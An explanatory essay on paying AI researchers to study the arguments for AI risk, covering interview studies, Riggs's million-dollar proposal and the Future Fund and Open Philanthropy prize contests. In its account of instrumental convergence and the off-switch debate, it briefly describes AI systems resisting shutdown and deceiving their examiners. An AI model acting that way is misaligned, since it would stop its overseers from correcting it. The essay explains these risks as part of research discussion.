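# Paying researchers to study the arguments for AI risk: methods, results and measurement

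## What paid engagement is and why anyone would fund it

*Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) describes how Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, cold-emailed eleven AI researchers and paid them for a 40-to-60-minute video call about reasons to worry about the long-term risks of AI. Five or six months later, the team asked the project's 97 interviewees whether the conversation had changed anything.

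Paid engagement means paying researchers for the time they spend studying or debating the case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, whatever they conclude. Gates's hour-long Zoom calls are a small example. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* (2022), a post on the web forum LessWrong, proposed a much larger scheme that would give a thousand leading AI researchers $1 million each for three months' work on the problem. Some supporters of such schemes hope to change researchers' minds or draw them into new research, while others would be just as pleased if a researcher found a flaw in the arguments.

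### The AI risk arguments

The AI risk arguments are that advanced AI could escape human control or otherwise cause a catastrophe for humanity. The argument about losing control rests on two claims.

The first is that a capable system may pursue goals its designers did not intend. Engineers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A system can score well while pursuing a different goal from the one its designers had in mind. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. Some writers, such as Field (2025) in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, use the word more broadly, for systems that pursue human values and interests. A system that faithfully serves a malicious user is aligned only in the first sense.

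The other claim, called instrumental convergence, is that a great many different goals would lead a system to seek the same means, such as self-preservation and resources. A system told to finish an analysis by Friday will fail if its operators switch it off on Wednesday, so it has a reason to resist shutdown, even if it doesn't fear death or feel anything. Extra money or computing power might also help it finish.

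A weak system with a reason to stay on can do little to prevent a shutdown. The argument becomes alarming only for a system that plans better than the people supervising it, since it might keep them from correcting it. The worst outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "we will permanently lose control of it" (quoted in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026).

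Every step of the argument has opponents. In a survey of 111 AI experts, Field found that 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives. If so, the argument fails at its first step. Field also found that 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. One respondent complained of drama with no data behind it, and another thought companies using AI unethically were a more pressing danger than AI turning on anyone. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, estimates of the probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%.

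### What the money buys

Paid engagement is a form of field-building, which is work meant to increase the number, quality or standing of people in a research field, rather than to do the research itself. The topic page *Building the field of AI safety* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, covers anything aimed at "growing, shaping or otherwise improving" AI safety as an intellectual community. The definition should include "otherwise improving" because a researcher who takes the fee, studies for a month and publishes a refutation may well have improved the field without enlarging it.

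Paid engagement differs from an ordinary research grant, which pays for research on a project that the applicant proposes and normally already thinks worth doing. A commenter on *Convincing All Capability Researchers* observed that existing money for independent safety researchers goes to people who already believe the problem is hard and important. The commenter found the idea of paying people to do research in order to change their minds new. A job, like a grant, pays for the work itself, but the employer sets the work and expects it to continue.

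Prizes reward results. SafeBench, a competition that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) lists on its page *Field Building*, offers $250,000 for benchmarks that assess or reduce risks from AI. An entrant can win without holding any view about catastrophe, and someone who thinks hard about it for six months but submits no entry isn't paid. An unpaid course does require study, but it depends on people curious enough to do it for free. These categories overlap in practice. CAIS has offered a small stipend with one of its introductory courses, and its seven-month philosophy fellowship combined study of the subject with research on it.

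One reason to pay for study rather than directly for research is leverage, since a small organisation can bring many people into the field. The main example in *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that counts itself among the field-builders, is BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety with a staff of seven. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot deserves credit for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it, so 1% would give about ten careers. Leverage also has a limit. *Now what*, an essay for would-be field-builders, points out that if everybody recruited, nobody would be left to do the research.

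A second reason to fund paid engagement is that many AI researchers have never looked closely at the arguments. In Field's sample, 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew nothing of it beyond the name. Those familiar with the idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity more than from real disagreement. That is possible, but the data are weak evidence for it. The correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and concern could easily lead to familiarity instead, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

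The reason for funding paid engagement that ought to appeal to sceptics is that it could improve the field itself. Researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study by outsiders, goes further and describes a community whose recruiting and production of knowledge reinforce each other. If that is right, ordinary recruitment will tend to keep the people it persuades and lose the rest, and agreement inside the field will look like stronger evidence than it is. One possible remedy is to pay people who disagree to stay and argue, but this works only if the fee does not depend on what they conclude.

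Field-building can also backfire. 80,000 Hours warns that a poor introduction may put people off, and that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage because they have high standards and good alternatives. It also reports that some critics think the field has done net harm, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. That worry applies especially to a programme aimed at people who build AI for a living.

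### From an invitation to changed work

A funder who wants paid engagement to produce new research is relying on a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The researcher must accept the invitation and study the material seriously rather than skim it for the fee. Studying it must change something the researcher believes, and that change must lead to different work. The researcher must then influence colleagues, by example or in conversation.

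Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a funder invites 100 researchers and pays $5,000 to each one who accepts. Twenty accept and all do the reading properly, eight of them change a belief, and two of those eight change what they work on. Only 2% of the original hundred change their work, even though the rates at each step are a moderate 20%, 40% and 25%. The funder has spent $100,000 on fees, or $50,000 for each researcher whose work changed, before paying any staff.

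The funder can't assume that the other eighty would have changed their beliefs at the same 40% rate, because people who accept such an invitation are probably more open to the subject than people who ignore it. A larger fee might bring in some of the eighty and lower the rate. The eight who changed a belief also may not have all moved in the same direction, and three of them might have become less worried about AI risk.

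The step from belief to work looks especially weak. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of respondents thought AI safety research deserved more priority than it was getting. Yet 80,000 Hours estimates that just over a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025, up from a few dozen in 2017. The comparison is rough, because people can want more of some research without wanting to do it, and because the survey's examples of safety research included making algorithms easier to interpret and policy work on the public benefits of AI, neither of which requires any belief in catastrophe. Still, the field would be much larger if agreement alone led people to work on it.

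The more ambitious proposals rely mostly on the last link, influence on colleagues. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* concedes that the thousand researchers would probably make no progress on alignment, but hopes that they would afterwards be more likely to say yes when others ask them whether alignment is a real unsolved problem. This is a claim about social influence, which the proposal does not measure.

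### Who takes part, and what would have happened anyway

Much depends on whether the participants are sceptics, who give the AI risk arguments little weight, or newcomers, who have not yet considered them. Some definitions of scepticism presume that the sceptics are wrong. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) quotes one on which sceptics dismiss or cast doubt on the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community. A programme meant to find out whether the arguments are sound cannot start from such a definition.

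Newcomers and sceptics may respond very differently to the same programme. One commenter on the million-dollar proposal guessed from experience that ten hours of conversation would have a decent chance of persuading a researcher who had not thought about the matter. The commenter thought a sceptic who had already considered it, and who then spent time judging alignment proposals, would more likely conclude that alignment researchers worry about edge cases that would never happen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI is likely to kill everyone. Of the 15 attendees who knew a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk afterwards and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The expert group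 was tiny, and its members were not sceptics, since they had arrived with estimates much like everyone else's.

To say that a programme caused a change, one needs to know the counterfactual, which is what the same people would have believed or produced without it. Suppose that, in the invented example, one of the two researchers who changed their work would have done so anyway after a year of alarming news about AI. The programme then changed only one person's work, and the cost per person changed was $100,000 instead of $50,000. Questioning the twenty participants can't settle this, because none of them lived through the year without the programme, but their guesses are usually the only evidence available. For *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes that train or place people in the field. None had published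 a comparison group of any kind, and those that discussed the counterfactual relied on what participants told them.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because those who take part differ from those who do not. Before Soares spoke at the Harvard talk, the audience's median answer was around 50%, while the median among AI researchers on a similar question in 2023 was 5%. Kestin and Soares attribute much of the gap to who chose to come, although they also asked people to assume that AI development would proceed largely unimpeded. Selection can also remove sceptics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions because he thought they reflected the doomers' perspective.

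The same effect can make a fellowship look more successful than it is. Thomas-Walters points to MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, where 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen were likely to enter the field anyway, so a high rate of alumni working in AI safety may reflect admissions more than teaching. Paid engagement reduces this problem slightly, because a fee can attract people who would never have volunteered, but it doesn't remove it, since people still choose whether to accept.

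A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants sense what the organisers hope to hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who answered the same questions again just after a talk on extinction may have felt pressure to give higher numbers. Their survey was anonymous and paid nobody. A researcher who has spent a month with friendly hosts, at the hosts' expense, has far more reason to be polite, so it matters who asks the questions and how long after the payments end they ask them.

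### The evidence so far

Most of what we know about paid engagement comes from studies of its parts. Gates's interviews cover an hour of conversation. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* reports how machine learning researchers rated a set of essays and talks. Those ratings are useful for choosing a reading list but don't show whether the reading changed anyone's work. For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts, a research group, tested a range of risk arguments and a control argument on members of the public. The control's average persuasiveness rating fell in the same range as those of the other arguments, which is a reason not to read much into such ratings alone.

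Longer formats have produced more detailed records from fewer participants. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement and the evidence that would settle it. One such project on AI risk took months, and *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that it produced little convergence. Fellowships report their fellows' publications and careers, but almost always without a comparison group.

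As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned researchers to paid deep engagement or to none. The closest is an experiment in Field's survey, which randomly assigned each expert to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the data were too weak to show that the warnings had any effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed anything short of a large shift. The reading also took less than five minutes.

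## Deciding what the money should buy

A funder has no trial to copy, so it must first decide whether it is paying to change researchers' minds, to have capable critics test the arguments for AI risk, or to produce new research. One programme may do a little of each, but the choice affects whom to invite, what to ask of them and what counts as failure.

### Persuasion, criticism and research

A funder who wants to change minds should look for undecided researchers whose colleagues listen to them. Most of the effort should go into conversation, because the organisers have to learn what each researcher doubts before they can respond. The researchers do not need to write anything. The funder should judge success by whether researchers still hold the new belief a year later, and should count a researcher who leaves less worried than before as a bad result.

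For a funder who wants the arguments tested, the same researcher may be a very good result. This funder should pay a competent sceptic to write a criticism that other people can check, and someone who defends the arguments has to answer it. The funder should also say beforehand what kind of objection would change its plans. It hardly matters whether the critic's opinion changes. A critic who finds a flaw in the argument has earned the fee even if they remain as sceptical as before, which isn't true of one who comes to share the hosts' view but writes nothing.

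Research depends more on ability than on holding a particular opinion. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still do good work on detecting deception in AI systems, if the problem is interesting and clearly posed. *Recruit the World's Best for AGI Alignment* (Colbourn, 2023) reports that the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written that only an irresistible technical problem would get him to work on alignment. He later began working on it after an offer from Jan Leike, then at OpenAI. Colbourn thinks a serious offer was enough to persuade him, but acknowledges that Aaronson had known about the subject for a long time.

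Combining the aims can undermine them. A large prize for a solution gives people a reason to insist that they have found one, which doesn't help organisers who want to learn how hard the problem is.

### A thousand researchers and a billion dollars

*Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post Logan Riggs published in April 2022, proposes a scheme that deliberately mixes persuasion and research. It would pay a thousand capability researchers, who work on making AI more powerful, $1 million each to spend three months on alignment. They would also compete for an extra $100 million, payable for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. The post builds on a comment whose author it doesn't name. Riggs suggested choosing the researchers by their citations and their standing at leading labs and universities, and admitted to having no idea how to approach researchers in China.

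Riggs did not expect to pay out the $100 million. People usually object that outsiders paid large sums to work on alignment would produce nothing good. Riggs called this "a feature, not a bug", because one could then tell any AI researcher that the thousand best people in the field had made no progress, even with a fortune on offer. The scheme therefore funds research mainly to persuade other researchers that alignment is hard. This is a little awkward, since participants can also read the post and may have doubts about a sponsor who hopes they fail.

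The comment that Riggs quoted claims, without evidence, that everyone would accept except about 20 people in industry whose pay is already enormous. That may well be true of university researchers, for whom the fee could be several years' salary, but paying people is a more reliable way to get them to take part than to get them to work hard. Riggs foresaw that some people might take the million, do little, and then complain that nobody had specified the problem properly.

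If they do try and fail, three months of failure should teach each of them very little. Imagine a researcher who is evenly split between thinking that alignment would take ten years and thinking that nobody will ever manage it. If nobody ever will, three months of failure is certain. If it takes ten years, three months of failure is still nearly certain, say 98%. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the researcher's belief that nobody will ever manage it rises from 50% to only 50.5%. The failure of a thousand people is stronger evidence, but only somewhat. Over three months they would put in 250 years of work, about a quarter of what the thousand or so people working full time on AI risk put in during 2025, so anyone their failure would convince could already look at the field's record.

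Participants might still learn a good deal from the attempt, such as why an obvious fix doesn't work. But in that case they are persuaded by studying the problem rather than by failing to solve it, and the organisers could provide that study more cheaply.

Persuading researchers that alignment is hard also doesn't necessarily persuade them that it is dangerous. One commenter proposed large prizes for progress on parts of the problem, expecting them to convince everyone that alignment is in the same class as the Riemann hypothesis. The prizes would advertise the difficulty of alignment, but the Riemann hypothesis has gone unproved for more than 160 years and people don't fear it. Riggs noted that a researcher might also agree that alignment is hard but think dangerous AI is too far off to matter. Riggs's answers included asking such people whether they had correctly predicted the past ten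 years of AI progress, and pointing out that a 10% chance of dying on the train home would keep anyone off the train.

The train argument works against people who neglect small risks, but not against those who think useful safety research can't begin until we know what advanced AI will look like. They could accept the 10% and still decline to start. Another commenter pointed out that, to them, alignment research now resembles work on the safety of the Boeing 747 before the Wright brothers had flown.

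The scheme also works only if participants stay persuaded after the money stops. A commenter repeated a second-hand story about a prominent sceptic who agreed with much of the case in conversation but returned to the old position a couple of days later. The person who told the story blamed the sceptic's incentives and surroundings. This is only gossip, but participants would go back to the same employers and colleagues in the fourth month. Direct argument doesn't have a strong record either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe was 0.10% before the project and 0.12% after.

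Riggs proposed one cheap check, asking people at the leading labs whether three months without progress would change their minds. People are not perfect judges of what would persuade them, but the survey would cost almost nothing compared with a billion dollars, and it should come first.

### Who decides what counts as a solution?

Several commenters objected that nobody can say what a solution to alignment would look like. One expected a thousand researchers to come back believing they had solved it without understanding why it was hard. Another imagined a dispute in which the researcher couldn't prove that a proposal would work, the judge couldn't prove that it would fail, and neither could test it because the advanced AI in question doesn't exist yet. The funder would then have spent a billion dollars, and a thousand eminent people would be telling their colleagues that alignment is easy.

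One remedy is to pose a narrower problem. Riggs and several commenters mention eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false report would look just as good to the people checking it. Success on a narrow problem is easier to recognise, but participants could dispute whether avoiding catastrophe depends on solving it. Another suggestion was a series of graded challenges, with a bronze award achievable in a couple of years and a gold award that would require a reliable way of detecting an AI that is trying to deceive its examiners.

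Another commenter proposed appointing judges instead of relying on definitions, with the judges' majority decision being final. The judges would also be available during the three months to say what they would count as progress. This seems the most workable answer, since thesis committees manage without a definition of a good thesis. But the participants must respect the judges, and outsiders have little reason to respect judges chosen by the alignment community.

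Even insiders don't always accept one another's refutations. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, co-wrote a proposal for making AI systems accept being switched off. The system would remain uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence, so if someone reached for the off switch, it would infer that it should probably stop. Critics, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, object that this works only while the system still has something to learn from people. Once it has learned all it can, it gains no new information when someone reaches for the switch, and it may calculate that carrying on would serve people better.

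Yudkowsky and others think this defeats the proposal. Russell doesn't, according to a commenter who had discussed it with him. If he remains unconvinced, a newcomer with $100 million at stake is unlikely to accept it without a dispute. Another commenter suggested Russell as an obvious judge because outsiders would find him hard to dismiss. That is a good reason to choose him, but he would be judging a dispute in which he has already taken a side.

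### Employers, side effects and numbers

AI companies would not want to lose their best staff for three months. One commenter expected managers to discredit the scheme and perhaps threaten to fire anyone who joined it. Another welcomed that prospect, reasoning that researchers would become curious about safety if their company tried to stop them from thinking about it. Others preferred to offer the companies a partnership, and noted that employment contracts rarely allow three months of leave. Colbourn suggested paying the employer as well, for instance by giving $5 million to the University of California, Los Angeles, and $10 million to its mathematician Terence Tao.

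The most practical suggestion was to stagger the leave, with an eighth of the researchers away at any time over two years. Later groups could then build on what earlier ones had tried. Nobody in the discussion mentioned that if the organisers drew the order by lot, the researchers still waiting would form a comparison group.

Riggs conceded that the plan could backfire by intensifying the race to build advanced AI. Anyone who warns a thousand leading researchers that AI may soon be powerful enough to end the world also tells them that it may soon be very powerful. The money could also lead some recipients to retire, take a long break or care less about future pay. One commenter said that five such sabbaticals would hardly matter, but 150 might. A funder who wants AI development to slow down may not mind, though a retired researcher has fewer colleagues to influence. Large fees could also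 reward people for having gone into AI. One commenter, who claimed to have stayed out of the field for fear of hastening the apocalypse, asked why there was no million for people who had done that.

Commenters also disagreed about whether the scheme needed a thousand people. One thought that a good programme for the 50 most influential researchers might be better than a half-hearted one for a thousand. Paying 50 researchers the same fee would cost $50 million. Another replied that the scale was what made the scheme new, because only a large number of failures would show the rest of the world how hard the problem was. The same person guessed that each extra researcher would add more value than the last until there were somewhere between 10 and 100, and less after that, with jumps in value at numbers large enough to make the news.

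Nobody had data, and the two were partly talking about different aims. A thousand participants would make a better headline than 50, but 50 is plenty to begin with if the aim is to change the participants' own minds, and the organisers could talk to each of them every week. A small programme would also show whether people accept the offer, make an effort and draw the intended lesson before anyone spends the other $950 million.

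### The challenge in reverse

One commenter answered with a parody proposal to pay a hundred leading alignment researchers $1 million each to spend three months explaining why AI will be misaligned, with an extra $100 million for an argument that capability researchers can't refute. In the parody, the alignment researchers would probably fail and afterwards be more likely to say that alignment is not a real problem.

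One reader who seriously took up the challenge admitted that they probably couldn't meet it but would still believe in the problem. The reader expected that Riggs's thousand researchers wouldn't change their minds either, for much the same reasons.

The parody shows the problem with using failure as evidence. Failure counts against a belief only to the extent that the belief made success likely. An alignment researcher who already thinks sceptics are stubborn learns little when they stay unconvinced, because that is what the researcher expected. The same is true of a sceptic who thinks alignment is a confused problem and spends three months on it without making headway. Both can predict the result and take it as confirmation.

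Some readers thought the reversed version would be worth running. One argued that alignment researchers should trust their arguments less if the arguments don't survive sceptics' scrutiny. Another replied that people had tried to convince sceptics for years, mostly without success, so by that reasoning alignment researchers should already have doubts. The first reader also defended the original scheme, arguing that too much optimism among capability researchers would do more harm than too much pessimism among alignment researchers. That may be true, but the relative harm of the two mistakes is no reason to count the other side's failure as evidence and ignore one's own.

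One commenter proposed a fairer contest, offering to talk to any open-minded sceptic for an hour every evening for three months, unpaid. If the sceptic hadn't come round by the end, the commenter expected to have changed sides. The result would be informative because either person could change their mind.

The commenter who found it new to pay people in order to change their minds also thought this aim called for a different kind of programme. They expected an ordinary safety grant to be less likely to attract sceptics than a very short, very well-paid offer that barely interrupts other work and includes a chance of a prize at the end.

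As of December 2026, nobody appears to have carried out Riggs's proposal, even with 50 people. The most similar proposal is Colbourn's, which would offer the world's most gifted people something like $5 million for a year's work on alignment. It could start with a two-week retreat, with one week for reading and one for discussion with alignment researchers, followed by longer contracts for those who showed real interest. Because Colbourn wanted research from them, his plan is open to Yudkowsky's objection that people who excel where good and bad results are easy to tell apart may do poorly where they aren't, and that the funders won't be able to tell the difference either. The objection doesn't apply to Riggs's proposal, because it doesn't require any good research. Colbourn thought somebody should at least test his idea, but he approached possible backers in private and found none willing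 to take it on. He was about to publish it when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and by 2023 he thought a global moratorium on developing advanced AI was more urgent.

### Paying to change the funder's own mind

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million to people who could correct its views on AI. The fund was deciding how to spend hundreds of millions of dollars, and its staff thought it quite possible that their interest in AI was "a misguided sideshow". They also hoped to test the common complaint that experts could easily refute the case for worrying about AI but can't be bothered to.

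The fund published numerical estimates by its leader, Nick Beckstead, and said how far an entrant would have to move them. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or transform the world to a similar degree.

| Question | Estimate | To win $500,000, move it to | To win $1.5 million, move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
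| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The largest prizes were easier to win by arguing in one direction than in the other. A probability of 15% equals odds of 3 to 17. Moving to 3%, or 3 to 97, means dividing those odds by nearly six, whereas moving to 75%, or 3 to 1, means multiplying them by 17. A sceptic could therefore win $1.5 million on the catastrophe question with much weaker evidence than someone who thought Beckstead's estimate was far too low would need.

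Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. So the fund arranged for a second panel, made up of superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts in tournaments. If this panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the author would get at least $200,000. The fund also offered $200,000 for a definitive statement or critique of its position, even if it didn't change the fund's estimates. This makes sense for a funder who wants criticism, since a good objection may clarify a question without settling it.

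Readers found faults in the design. If two essays each moved Beckstead halfway to a threshold, it was unclear whether both authors, one or neither would be paid, though the rules allowed the fund to split a prize. An author with evidence on both sides had a reason to leave out the evidence for one of them. One reader proposed paying for every shift in Beckstead's view in proportion to its size. Another answered that small shifts are worth very little to a funder because they change few decisions, and those only slightly. By this reasoning, moving a tenth of the way to a threshold might be worth a hundredth as much as moving the full distance.

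A more serious complaint was that entrants didn't know what Beckstead based his view on. Outside experts had reviewed several of the reports behind it, and one reader thought some of the reviews were damning, though others thought that reader was exaggerating. Without knowing why those reviews had changed so little, a new critic could only guess at what might persuade him. Beckstead did point entrants to a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and said he would probably change his estimate if someone showed the probabilities in its premises were badly off.

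The prize drew some substantial work. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists an essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts on weaknesses in the basic case for AI risk, and another by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argue that AI would not take over the world by out-planning everyone. But FTX filed for bankruptcy before the December deadline, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid, so the test of whether large sums could change a funder's mind ended without a result.

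Open Philanthropy (2022), a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced a smaller contest so that the entrants' work wouldn't be wasted. Six essays would share $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, 2023), less than a sixth of one of the Future Fund's top prizes. The rules set no thresholds, and a panel of staff would give 67% of the weight to how far an essay changed a judge's beliefs and 33% to how well it clarified the concepts. The judges' estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe, if AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to a particular judge.

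The contest drew 135 entries. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) lists the six winning entries, most of which argue for less concern. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one of the two $50,000 first prizes. They argued that if investors expected AI to transform or destroy the world soon, they would save less and interest rates would be higher than they are, so either the markets are badly wrong or such AI is not close. Quintin Pope won the other first prize for arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to leap suddenly ahead of its alignment. David Wheaton, who won a second prize, estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would by default feign good behaviour in training.

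Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000, more than any essay received, for a forecasting tournament. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament but considered it the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

Schukraft told a reader that the winning entries had not moved the judges' own views "a ton". He added that a contest for the best challenges to their view would naturally produce winners more sceptical than they were. The announcement says the judges didn't endorse every argument and had rewarded some essays for clearly stating a conclusion they rejected. It also says a different panel might reasonably have picked other winners.

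That is a respectable outcome for a contest meant to collect good criticism, but a rather weak one for a contest that gave 67% of the weight to changing the judges' beliefs. A reader asked whether any entry had changed any panellist's mind, and how, and got no reply in the thread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had already published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates, complained that nobody could tell which of the essay's points the judges had found useful. Another reader was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to have become less worried about AI. The panel had published the range of its estimates before the contest, and publishing it again afterwards would have cleared up much of this confusion.

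## Choosing whom to pay and on what terms

A funder who pays for people's time has to decide whom to invite, whereas a contest organiser accepts whoever enters. The main candidates are newcomers, informed sceptics, senior researchers with influence, and academics from other fields.

### Four groups to invite

Newcomers are probably the easiest to interest, because they have no public position to defend. They are also plentiful, since most of the AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. But someone new to the arguments can't easily tell a weak step from an unfamiliar one, and may defer to hosts who have argued the case for years. That may not matter to a funder looking for recruits, but it makes a newcomer's agreement very weak evidence for a funder who wants to know whether the arguments are sound.

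Informed sceptics are the best people to pay for criticism because they already know the arguments and can go straight to the step they reject. Paying them is risky if the funder hopes to change their minds, since a month of debate may leave them with the same view, better arguments for it and a larger audience. Organisers will also be tempted to invite sceptics they already get on with. If those sceptics disagree with the organisers only over whether the risk is 2% or 10%, people who reject the whole framework can fairly object that their view was left out.

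Senior researchers review papers, award grants and train students, so a professor who comes to think the subject respectable can help it without ever working on it. But if an eminent professor takes the fee and then tells a conference that the arguments have no merit, far more people will listen than would listen to a student. And if a paid professor praises the arguments, opponents can say the funder bought the praise.

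Academics from other fields may notice assumptions that AI researchers take for granted. One of the two first-prize essays in Open Philanthropy's contest relied on ordinary economics about interest rates, which most machine learning researchers would not have thought to use. There seems to be room for more work from other fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that the field's grants and fellowships favour technical methods over research on people, and asks funders to allow for the higher cost of studying people. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a chapter on the donors, also finds them unusually focused on technical problems. However, an outsider who knows little about machine learning may spend all the paid time refuting an argument nobody makes. A good participant may also finish with new questions and no funding to answer them, although the Center for AI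 Safety has supported philosophers for several months of such work.

### Which researchers respond to a conversation?

The most detailed data on whom to invite come from Gates's 97 interviews. In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) looked for anything about a researcher that would predict how such an interview would go.

The argument about losing control rests on two claims, unintended goals and instrumental convergence. Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they accepted both claims and agreed that each was dangerous. Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to do anything new in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 42 reported a lasting effect and 12 reported doing something new.

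Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a score that rises as other researchers cite more of a person's papers. Those sympathetic to the arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (the correlation was 0.37 in magnitude). But Gates found that neither a researcher's sympathy nor their forecast of when AGI would arrive predicted whether the interview would have an effect months later.

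The only good predictor of whether people later reported a lasting effect was whether they had said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Nobody who said they hadn't changed their mind went on to report a new action. This could help an organiser decide whom to invite back, but not whom to invite in the first round. Each person also gave both answers to the same interviewer, so agreeable people may have said yes both times.

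People who thought AGI would never arrive hardly ever reported changing their minds, though some held that view loosely. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen, nine also gave a rough timescale for it in the same conversation.

None of the 12 people who took a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. Gates put that question to only 55 of the 97, and suspects they took it to mean whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing research. Gates concluded that organisers should bring researchers concrete problems related to their current work, rather than general philosophical ideas.

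These results warrant a good deal of caution. Gates calls the analysis messy and, after spending more than 40 hours on it, gave up on publishing the full working. Gates also avoided asking anyone who seemed frustrated the question about changing one's mind, so it went mainly to people who seemed likely to say yes. *Analyze transcripts*, the project's statistical report, acknowledges that one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories, without blinding, and that the interviewer did not check all of it.

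Gates also examined dozens of relationships without correcting for their number, and about one in twenty unrelated pairs will look significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value (the probability of getting so strong a result by chance) by the number of tests. The link between changing one's mind and a lasting effect (p = 0.0004) would stay significant after correcting for more than 100 tests. The link between sympathy and university rank (p = 0.002) would stay significant for only about 25, so a funder shouldn't choose universities based on it. Gates says not to trust most of the findings about subfields, where reinforcement learning researchers looked more sympathetic than computer vision researchers.

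*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations that Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had during his master's degree and PhD in Tübingen. He reached his conclusions without statistics. The conversations ranged from short chats beside a poster to invited talks, and most were with doctoral students.

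Most people Hobbhahn talked to were more open to the subject of AI risk than he had expected. Bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive but the furthest from doing research. Doctoral students could follow the technical arguments but had usually committed themselves to another topic. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. Hobbhahn suggests this was because their status depends on their current field and they had seen earlier waves of AI hype come to nothing. He was also a student talking to his seniors, which probably made them less receptive.

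This seems to contradict what Gates found about eminent researchers, but a funder can't tell from Hobbhahn or Gates whether senior people are harder to interest. Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful of professors, and Gates's interviewees had all accepted a paid invitation, which the most dismissive professors presumably ignored. Also, a post at a famous university isn't necessarily a senior one.

Hobbhahn did better when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands about what happens inside a neural network, than when he began with extinction. He also stopped trying to convince people and explained why some researchers worry, which made him more open to criticism. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they did. Many preferred to relabel their existing project as safety research, as Hobbhahn admits he used to do. In a later comment,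 when he was talking mostly to lawmakers, journalists and campaigners, he guessed that fewer than one in ten spread the message or meaningfully changed their actions. A funder who pays for new research should expect some relabelling and ask what participants would have worked on anyway.

Both sets of conversations took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A researcher who thought then that AGI would never arrive may have a different reason for scepticism now.

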